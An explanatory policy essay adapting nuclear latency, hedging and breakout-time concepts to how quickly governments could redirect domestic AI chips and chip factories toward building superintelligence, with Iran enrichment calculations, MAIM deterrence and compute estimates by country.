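# Domestic computing capacity as a latent means to build superintelligence quickly

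## Nuclear latency, hedging and breakout time

Companies and governments are building data centers, and factories for the chips inside them, mainly for economic reasons. A government could use the same machines for a fast national attempt to build superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nuclear strategists have faced a comparable situation since the 1940s, because a civil nuclear industry includes plants that can also make the core of a bomb. They have developed a vocabulary for it, but few authors have so far applied it directly to AI.

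Nuclear latency is the condition of having the technical means to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat 2014), a Wilson Center workshop report, counts facilities, materials and expertise among those means, including the tacit knowledge people gain by doing the work. Latency is fairly common. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) identifies 33 countries that have at some point operated the most sensitive nuclear plants, even if only at laboratory scale, while nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

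### Plants that serve reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90 percent. To raise the share, enrichment plants convert the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall and leave the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into cascades. The same process works beyond 5 percent, so operators can make bomb material in a plant built for reactor fuel by feeding the product back in or rearranging the pipes.

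Plutonium is a second route to a bomb. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which remains in the intensely radioactive spent fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves that fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. The owner can then use it in fresh reactor fuel or in a bomb core.

These two kinds of plant matter more than reactors do. Fuhrmann describes three steps to building a usable bomb: obtaining the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), making it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. The first step is by far the hardest, and a country that runs reactors on imported fuel and sends the spent fuel away has not taken it.

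### A condition and a policy

Latency describes what a country could do, and the Wilson Center participants recognized that it doesn't show what the country intends. A country can move closer to a weapon without meaning to, simply because its nuclear power industry grows. Hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option to build a weapon within short reach without deciding to build it. The usual definition comes from Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002), which describes a strategy in which a state keeps, or at least seems to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons." The option has to rest on the country's own technical capacity, and the time needed to produce a weapon can range from several weeks to a few years. *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, a 2014 case study, shortens this definition to "nuclear latency with intent."

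Scholars define nuclear latency differently. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve "latency" for capability that accumulates without any plan for a weapon. They also distinguish an advanced form of hedging, the nuclear threshold, at which a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Fuhrmann and many others use "latency" more broadly, so that every state that hedges also has latency.

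Hedging is hard to identify because a country that hedges may own plants identical to those of a country with no interest in weapons, and governments are unlikely to announce that they are hedging. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, concluded that intelligence estimates and later scholarship had repeatedly inferred an intent to build weapons where little or none existed.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, classifies hedgers by their circumstances, as Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*. If a state faces no acute security threat, Narang expects "technical hedging," in which it develops the relevant technology and its position on weapons is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never." If a state faces such a threat but a great power has formally promised to protect it, he expects "insurance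 hedging," in which the state shortens its path to a bomb and lets it be known that it would build one if the protector left. A threatened state without a protector becomes a "hard hedger" if it lacks a domestic consensus for the bomb, and it remains close to deciding to build one until that consensus forms. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of technical hedging, Japan and Germany of insurance hedging, and Sweden and Switzerland of hard hedging.

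Almost everyone cites Japan. It has reprocessing technology, a large stock of separated plutonium and a solid-fuel space rocket that could be the basis for a long-range missile. It is also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing, under international inspection. According to Narang, Japanese leaders of all parties have mentioned the nuclear option whenever the region grew more dangerous, and Washington has responded each time by reaffirming its protection. Japanese officials studied the option after China's first nuclear test in the 1960s and again in 1995, during a crisis over North Korea. Both times they concluded that Japan should keep relying on the United States.

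Japan's well-known nuclear hedge may not be a national strategy. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* cites the political scientist Llewelyn Hughes, who sees only "institutional hedging", in which officials never adopted the option as national policy but made sure that the formal barriers to it stayed surmountable. One of the Wilson Center participants attributed the program entirely to industry and prestige. It is also unclear how quickly Japan could build a weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that it could have a crude device within a year, and other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years. In an interview with Shellenberger in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Narang gave the customary figure of three to six months and added that "no one really knows."

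### Calculating a breakout time

Breakout is the decision to use latent capacity to build a weapon as fast as possible, and breakout time runs from that decision to the finished weapon. In practice, analysts usually calculate only the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, because that is the part they can quantify. Levite and Dalton report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets the amount for a first weapon at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The 25 kilograms counts only the uranium-235, so uranium enriched to 90 percent would weigh about 28 kilograms in total.

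Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). For a plant that turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the formula is:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium, makes a 90 percent product and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Each kilogram of product then takes about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. One bomb takes about 6,100 kilograms of natural uranium and 5,400 SWU.

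Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, performs roughly 0.9 SWU a year, though estimates vary, so about 6,000 of them would need a year to produce material for one bomb. Fuelling one large power reactor for a year takes more than 100,000 SWU. A plant with that capacity could, in principle, produce material for about twenty bombs a year.

Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes much less time from a partly enriched stock, because many of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Enriching to reactor grade, 3.67 percent, means removing other atoms until only about 190 remain. At 20 percent about 35 remain, at 60 percent about 12, and at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, about 8. Most of the removal is therefore done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. The table applies the SWU formula to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, the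 number that a 2015 agreement allowed Iran to use for enrichment. The calculation assumes that a plant starting from enriched stock leaves waste of natural grade, and it ignores the time needed to rearrange the cascades.

| Starting material (share of uranium-235) | Uranium needed for one bomb | Separative work remaining | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
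| Reactor grade (3.67%) | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 115 SWU | 9 days |

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The agreement is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Before the agreement, Iran was enriching uranium with roughly 10,000 IR-1s, had thousands more installed, and held several tonnes of reactor-grade material. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 machines starting from that stock would have needed about two months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice a breakout and governments would have time to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or force.

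The main limits follow from that target. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. For fifteen years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That stock contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, a quarter of what one bomb requires at that enrichment. If Iran had made a quarter of a bomb's material from the stock and the rest from natural uranium, it would have needed about 4,400 SWU, which 5,060 IR-1s produce in just under a year.

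The limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium depended on each other. Without the cap on enriched uranium, the same number of centrifuges would have given a breakout time of only four months. Iran also agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak so that it would produce little weapons-grade plutonium, and not to reprocess spent fuel for fifteen years. Inspectors gained access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the mills that processed uranium ore, to make it harder for Iran to equip and supply a secret plant.

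According to Shaw, Narang treats the agreement as a model because it delayed the program and deepened divisions inside Iran over whether to seek a bomb. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent (the last row of the table) and had accumulated enough for several bombs by the time Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in 2025.

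### What breakout time leaves out

To make a weapon from enriched uranium gas, engineers still have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, surround it with a mechanism that sets off the chain reaction at the right instant, and make the package small and sturdy enough to deliver. Levite and Dalton list four things a state needs besides fissile material: a warhead, a delivery vehicle, armed forces able to handle the weapons, and an overall strategy. A state can be much further along on one requirement than on another. In 1977, for example, South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site but had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material and related activities, but no international body has a formal mandate to assess the rest.

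One bomb may not be enough, either. Participants in the workshop that Pilat summarized pointed out that Japan, facing China, would need a force able to survive a first strike and hit back. Building such a force takes far longer than producing 25 kilograms of fissile material.

The people who make these estimates also introduce errors. Scientists inside a program may overpromise, as Iraq's apparently did when they offered Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible. Foreign experts tend to reason from how their own countries built bombs decades ago, with standards of caution and reliability that a state in a hurry might not share. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded in 2010 that any general measure of latency was "likely to be a chimera."

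The calculation above assumes a known plant with a known number of machines, so its largest omission is secrecy. The Washington Institute, a think tank, distinguishes overt breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants or first leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), from moving material to a secret site. Covert breakout, which Levite and Dalton call "sneak-out," takes place at hidden sites or under cover of ordinary work. They presume it takes longer than overt breakout, but consider it extremely difficult to estimate the difference rigorously.

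Building a bomb in secret may also be the more likely route. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes three ways of actively pursuing a bomb, apart from hedging: sprinting, hiding, and building under the protection of a great power that chooses to ignore the program. Only major powers can sprint, because others cannot easily stop them, and NDU Press (2024), in a review of Narang's book, notes that all of those powers already have nuclear weapons. Most future proliferators would have to hide. If Narang is right, the standard breakout figure measures how long an open sprint would take, which few of them would choose.

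A rival is most concerned with the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and when the rival can no longer respond to it. Late detection leaves the rival less time to act. Sometimes the window is long enough. Saddam Hussein started a crash nuclear weapons program in August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, and hoped for a first weapon by April 1991, but the American-led coalition had won the war by the end of February.

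### Influence without a bomb

A state may benefit from being able to break out even if it never intends to. Latent deterrence means influencing rivals through the ability to build a weapon, without possessing one. In the chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann's theory of how this could work starts from three requirements of any deterrent threat. The state making the threat must be able to carry it out, there must be some chance that it will, and the rival must believe that holding back will spare it from punishment.

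Fuhrmann describes three mechanisms of deterrence. In deterrence by proliferation, the threat is to acquire the bomb, which many governments would regard as a punishment. Gamal Abdel Nasser made this threat in 1961, when he declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Deterrence by delayed attack adds the threat that a country, if invaded, would assemble a weapon during the war and strike with it. China and North Korea have reason to consider this when dealing with Japan. Deterrence by doubt works when a country is so close to having a bomb that outsiders cannot be sure it doesn't already have one. In the early 1990s the CIA thought it as likely as not that North Korea already had a bomb or two, and this may have influenced some American officials when they considered attacking it in 1994.

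The main weakness of threatening to build nuclear weapons in response to an attack is delay. An attacker may not foresee the danger, may discount a punishment months away, or may expect to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and no state without nuclear weapons today could build one in that time. Second, building and using nuclear weapons would have severe consequences for the state making the threat, so others may not believe it. Third, the threat can backfire. A rival that mistakes hedging for a race to the bomb may build its own, or may launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a future capability rather than an imminent assault.

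Fuhrmann therefore expects latent deterrence to work only under three conditions. The state must have a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, so that it could build a bomb quickly. The stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. And it must convince others that it is not already racing for the bomb.

The first and last of these conditions are in tension. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state too close to the bomb can no longer reassure anyone, and so loses influence. Fuhrmann (2025) discusses this argument in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, but thinks that being close helps on balance, as long as the program stays visibly restrained.

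Other scholars doubt that latency can deter. Kenneth Waltz argued that a capacity to break out would invite instability, and the British strategist Michael Quinlan thought it imprudent to count on so much foresight from every government. But much of this criticism addressed proposals for nuclear powers to dismantle their arsenals and rely on the ability to rebuild them. Latency can still be useful to a state that has no arsenal, even if it is a poor substitute for one. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, has argued that actual weapons trump potential ones. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) calls latency a slippery concept but accepts that countries do appear to gain at least some deterrent effect from it.

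### Terms from AI

The rough counterpart in AI to the plants and centrifuges is compute, meaning AI chips and the amount of calculation they can perform. Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips make a model by processing very large amounts of data or practice tasks and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, write software or carry out an experiment. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because the term describes a level of ability rather than a particular design, there is no agreed figure for the compute needed to reach it that is comparable to the IAEA's 25 kilograms.

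## What an AI breakout would be, and where the nuclear comparison fails

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI, argues that states will deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and that governments should make this standoff more stable. It also urges states to build factories for advanced AI chips on their own territory, which would add to the capacity that makes a breakout possible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

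### Sabotage abroad and chip factories at home

The three call their regime mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. A state close to building superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and gain weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Either way, the rivals have reason to disable the project, and a state that expects them to do so has less reason to start.

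The attacks would escalate in steps. Intelligence agencies would first learn what they could about the project. Hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage a model's training or tamper with a chip factory. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, then strike the data center with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also believe that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, though they want governments to maintain it by agreeing on the steps of escalation, allowing inspections and building data centers in remote places.

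They argue for domestic chip factories mainly because Taiwan is the West's only source of the most advanced AI chips. They write that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance that China will invade the island within a decade. An invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, because China has been spending heavily on its own factories. They also expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has. They liken the investment they want to the Manhattan Project's spending at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium.

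Oak Ridge supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, so the comparison also suggests why a rival might object. If governments had reason to worry about Iran's enrichment plants, a state that fears a rival's dash to superintelligence has reason to worry about the factories that would supply it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not address this conflict. They come near it when they ask states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. Elsewhere they suggest that superpowers compete in chip production instead of each trying to be the only one with capable AI, and their conclusion presents domestic chipmaking as a safer outlet for rivalry. But they do not discuss how quickly a state could switch those chips to a superintelligence project. The omission may reflect how loosely the paper's parts fit together. The commentator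 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the section on competitiveness, which contains the advice on chips, "feels somewhat tacked on," and Hendrycks and colleagues tell readers they can skip it.

### Defining an AI breakout

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to a ready-made definition. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. Their glossary defines breakout time as the time a country would need to "develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities," probably in violation of an agreement or monitoring. These activities include intermediate steps. For example, they ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, and how long a state would need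 to build a hidden data center.

This definition is too broad for a national dash to superintelligence because it includes intermediate steps that a country might take for other reasons. It is also too narrow because it presupposes rules or monitoring to evade, and no international agreement yet limits how capable an AI system a country may build. In a closer adaptation of the nuclear term, an AI breakout is a government's decision to use the compute within its reach to build superintelligence as fast as possible, whether or not that breaks a rule. Breakout time is the time from that decision to a working system.

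A government could get compute for a superintelligence project in two ways. Conversion means switching over chips that already run commercial work. Expansion means adding new chips, buildings and power after the government decides to start the project. In an enrichment plant, conversion would correspond to rearranging the pipes between existing centrifuges, and expansion to building and installing more centrifuges. Barnett and Scher raise both possibilities, though they don't use these terms. They ask how much compute the United States would have if it pooled everything inside its borders, and how far chip production could grow if the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC got a trillion-dollar government contract.

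The government can convert only the hardware that companies have already installed, and some of it may be unsuitable. Some chips are designed for inference, and Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether developers could use them for training. Chips spread across many sites are harder to combine into a single project, and every chip the government takes stops serving paying customers.

Expansion has become slower as AI projects have grown, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Developers of leading models once needed to rent only small amounts of compute. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of chips, which required long negotiations and waits for delivery. To go further, they need new data centers and more capacity at chip factories. A government in a hurry would therefore have to rely at first on converting chips that companies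 had already installed for commercial reasons, and that supply would largely determine how fast it could start.

### Matching the parts

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the quantity of each matters, so they want governments to track chips as they track fissile material. The comparison suits that part of the paper, which is about keeping chips away from terrorists. For a breakout, though, centrifuges are a closer counterpart, because chips and centrifuges are both reusable machines, whereas uranium is the material that centrifuges process. The pairings in this table are inferences from how the two industries operate, and none of these authors proposes them as a set.

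| Nuclear program | AI counterpart | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that makes centrifuges | Chip factory, or fab | Sets how fast capacity can grow | A country can own many chips without having a fab |
| Installed centrifuges | Installed AI chips | Serve either ordinary or feared purposes | Chips also run the finished system |
| Partly enriched uranium | Trained models and research code | Represent work already done | Models and code can be copied or stolen |

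Chip factories matter most in a breakout that takes a long time. A country that imports its chips could redirect the ones it already has to building superintelligence, but it could not keep expanding for long if its suppliers cut it off. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran had a similar concern when they secured inspectors' access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

A country can switch off its centrifuges once it has enough enriched uranium for its bomb, but after an AI breakout it would still need its chips to run the superintelligent system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A state that barely managed to train a superintelligent system might be able to run only a few copies.

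Trained models and research code shorten the path to superintelligence, as partly enriched uranium shortens the path to a bomb. In an extreme case described by Barnett and Scher, a country already has models that can automate AI research, so its breakout time may be very short even with little compute. To lengthen it, the country might have to delete those models and go back to weaker ones.

Other governments would struggle to confirm that a state had given up a model. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave the country, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Theft is also a realistic danger, since Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could secure their models against the most capable states. A rival with enough chips could shorten its breakout time by stealing a better model.

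### Where the match breaks down

The comparison is weakest in defining when a breakout is complete. An analyst who calculates a nuclear breakout time can stop at 25 kilograms of fissile material. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no such threshold. The gap between rivals matters most, so the United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching some level a week before China. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that even a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. But it allows that superintelligence could have a similar all-or-nothing effect if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage.

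Analysts could measure the time to an earlier milestone instead. Hendrycks and colleagues see no clear finish line even for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people, because a model can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at easier ones. They would rather watch for sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Autonomous research is the most relevant to a breakout, since a state that had it could set AI systems to work on the remaining steps. But Delaney considers the threshold for autonomous research fuzzy too, and a rival may have trouble seeing when a country crosses it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises this difficulty as an objection to MAIM.

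Commercial AI development also has no natural stopping point before the feared capability. Companies that make reactor fuel have little reason to enrich uranium anywhere near 90 percent, and Iran's centrifuges would not have produced weapons-grade material unless someone had decided to make it. AI companies, by contrast, compete to make their models more capable, and several openly aim to surpass people at most cognitive work. They are also spending on a scale that governments have rarely matched for a single technology. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US economic output. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's share at 0.4 percent.

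A breakout would therefore accelerate work already under way, and its value to a government would depend on how much time it saved. Suppose companies would reach superintelligence in three years without intervention, and a national dash would take two. The government would gain one year, but it would alarm its rivals and disrupt its own economy.

A government would also have to take control of machines it does not own. As an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out, the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in state-imposed isolation, while private companies lead in AI and some publish their models openly. Hendrycks and two colleagues describe a possible US takeover. Officials would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and send AI chips to a guarded compound in the desert. The three oppose such a project,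 partly because rivals could easily see and attack it.

Staffing the compound might be harder than equipping it. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up at least 10% of researchers, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Private ownership also complicates deterrence, because a company could speed up its own work without any decision in Washington, and Beijing might mistake this for a national breakout.

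Algorithmic progress in AI has no close equivalent in uranium enrichment. For a given starting material and level of waste, physics fixes the separative work that a bomb requires. Better centrifuges do that work faster, just as better chips do calculations faster. But AI researchers also find methods that reach the same result with fewer calculations. Barnett and Scher warn that such progress may greatly reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. A country's breakout time could then fall even if it installed no new chips, and a treaty limit on chips that was strict in one year might be loose a few years later.

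AI systems could speed this up by doing the research themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall pace of research rose only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A shortage of chips might still slow the research, because the copies would need hardware both to run and to do experiments. Barnett and Scher consider it an open question how much the research would depend on hardware.

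Finally, nobody knows whether any amount of compute would be enough to build superintelligence. Engineers with enough highly enriched uranium and a sound design can be confident that their bomb will explode, but nobody has yet built superintelligence. There is good evidence that compute matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests, and they note that the underlying trends have held as compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. This supports the expectation that more compute will bring more capable models, but it doesn't show how much compute superintelligence requires, or whether it also requires new ideas.

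People who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a dash is worth attempting. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Epoch AI argues that, given such uncertainty, it is sensible to expand compute tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue, since a thousandfold expansion might be wasted. A government racing to finish before its rivals could react would have fewer chances to stop and check. It might also build superintelligence and then lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if anyone lets AI systems improve themselves at full speed with today's safeguards.

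### What a loose comparison can still do

Because of these differences, policymakers can't apply the nuclear calculation to AI unchanged, but they may not need an exact match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy, though it acknowledges that critics often reject nuclear-inspired proposals because the technologies differ. The Modern War Institute essay finds a "partial utility" in the comparison, as long as people keep the differences in mind, because no other body of strategic thought deals with mutual vulnerability and escalation as thoroughly as nuclear strategy does.

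The missing threshold may also matter less for deterrence than for calculation. Delaney points out that Russia has no precise rule for predicting which jet or drone incursions a NATO country would respond to by shooting the aircraft down, yet the possibility still restrains Russia. Similarly, the United States might hold back from an all-out race without knowing exactly when China would begin sabotage.

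Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have been more skeptical of the parallel between MAIM and MAD. Under MAIM, a state threatens a preventive attack on a capability that does not yet exist, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of MAIM's threats. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who questioned the parallel in 2025, still draws on nuclear history. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) use the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry to argue for making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

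Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents that fit nuclear latency better than MAD. They mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment program, and the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to cripple China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. In both cases a government worried about what a rival would soon be able to build.

Read this way, the comparison can show whether some policies would lengthen or shorten a country's breakout time, even where it cannot give a number. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen their breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. However much compute superintelligence requires, a country with fewer chips would generally need longer to reach it. By the same reasoning, the domestic chip factories that Hendrycks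 and colleagues recommend would shorten a country's breakout time, because they would give it more chips to convert and make it easier to replace imports if a rival cut them off.

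## Installed chips and the factories that make more

In a breakout, conversion uses the AI chips already installed and running, while expansion uses the new chips that factories deliver each month.

Production of AI chips is currently very large compared with the number already installed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's installed AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of that year was less than a year old.

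### From wafer to working cluster

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, machines use light to print circuits on the wafer layer by layer, a process called lithography. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the calculations. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the leading AI chips but rely on TSMC to make the dies. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

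Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Three companies dominate the memory industry: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that HBM makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip goes through a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, almost always in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the finished chips in servers. Finally, engineers install the servers in a data center, connect them with fast networking and test them until thousands of chips work together as a cluster.

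Manufacturers rarely publish how long each step takes. The times in this table are rules of thumb for a factory that already has its machines and can start the order at once.

| Step | Rough time | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | 3 to 5 months | Taiwan, with Dutch lithography machines |
| High-bandwidth memory (made in parallel) | 5 to 6 months | South Korea and the United States |
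| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Taiwan |
| Servers | A few weeks | Mostly Taiwanese companies, with plants in several countries |
| Installation in a finished data center | Weeks to months | The host country |

A new order would therefore take about six to nine months to become a working cluster. In 2026, though, factories can't start new orders immediately. According to CNAS, TSMC has run its 3-nanometer lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, near or above planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its newer 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. Building another fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer, largely because of its clean rooms, where a speck of dust can destroy a chip.

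The bottleneck in chip production also keeps changing. Packaging held back production in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks of 2025, while CNAS considers logic wafers and memory the tightest constraints in 2026. A government that paid for more of one component would soon run short of another. Even the trillion-dollar contract with TSMC that Barnett and Scher imagine might bring few additional chips in its first two years, unless TSMC and the memory companies diverted capacity from other products. AI companies have grown partly by outbidding smartphone makers for wafers. A government could order a fab on its own territory to shift capacity to AI chips, but not a fab abroad.

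### How much compute each country has

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures compute in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a kind of low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents of AI compute by the most recent count, reported in January 2026 in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Those chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be some 11 million H100 equivalents. China probably had about 2 million, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that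 smugglers had brought in 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. That leaves about 2 million for all other countries.

These totals are already far out of date. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. If the recent pace held through 2026, the world would add about 25 million H100 equivalents that year and end it with about 40 million, about 30 million of them in the United States.

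The American share is also rising. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration means that the US government could reach most American compute through a handful of companies, although the 71 percent is not a national share, since some of their chips are abroad. Epoch AI also points out that the leading AI developers use only part of the world's compute. A government could assemble more than any one developer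 now uses by pooling the chips of several owners.

The chips are also concentrated in a few places. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database contain an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The largest single site had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, which amounts to doubling every seven months. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, more than half of what all of China probably had at the end of 2025. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had 130,000 in January, and Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

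### Why estimates for China differ

No government publishes a count of its AI chips. Epoch AI infers how many chips each chip company has sold from what the companies tell investors, analysts' estimates and press reports. To divide Nvidia's chips among their owners, it starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue, then checks the result against those customers' spending. Most of the sales estimates have a 90 percent confidence interval of about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. The estimates include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on and chips that owners have retired.

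Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to work out national shares. 何 explains that this is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so analysts can follow shipments from there.

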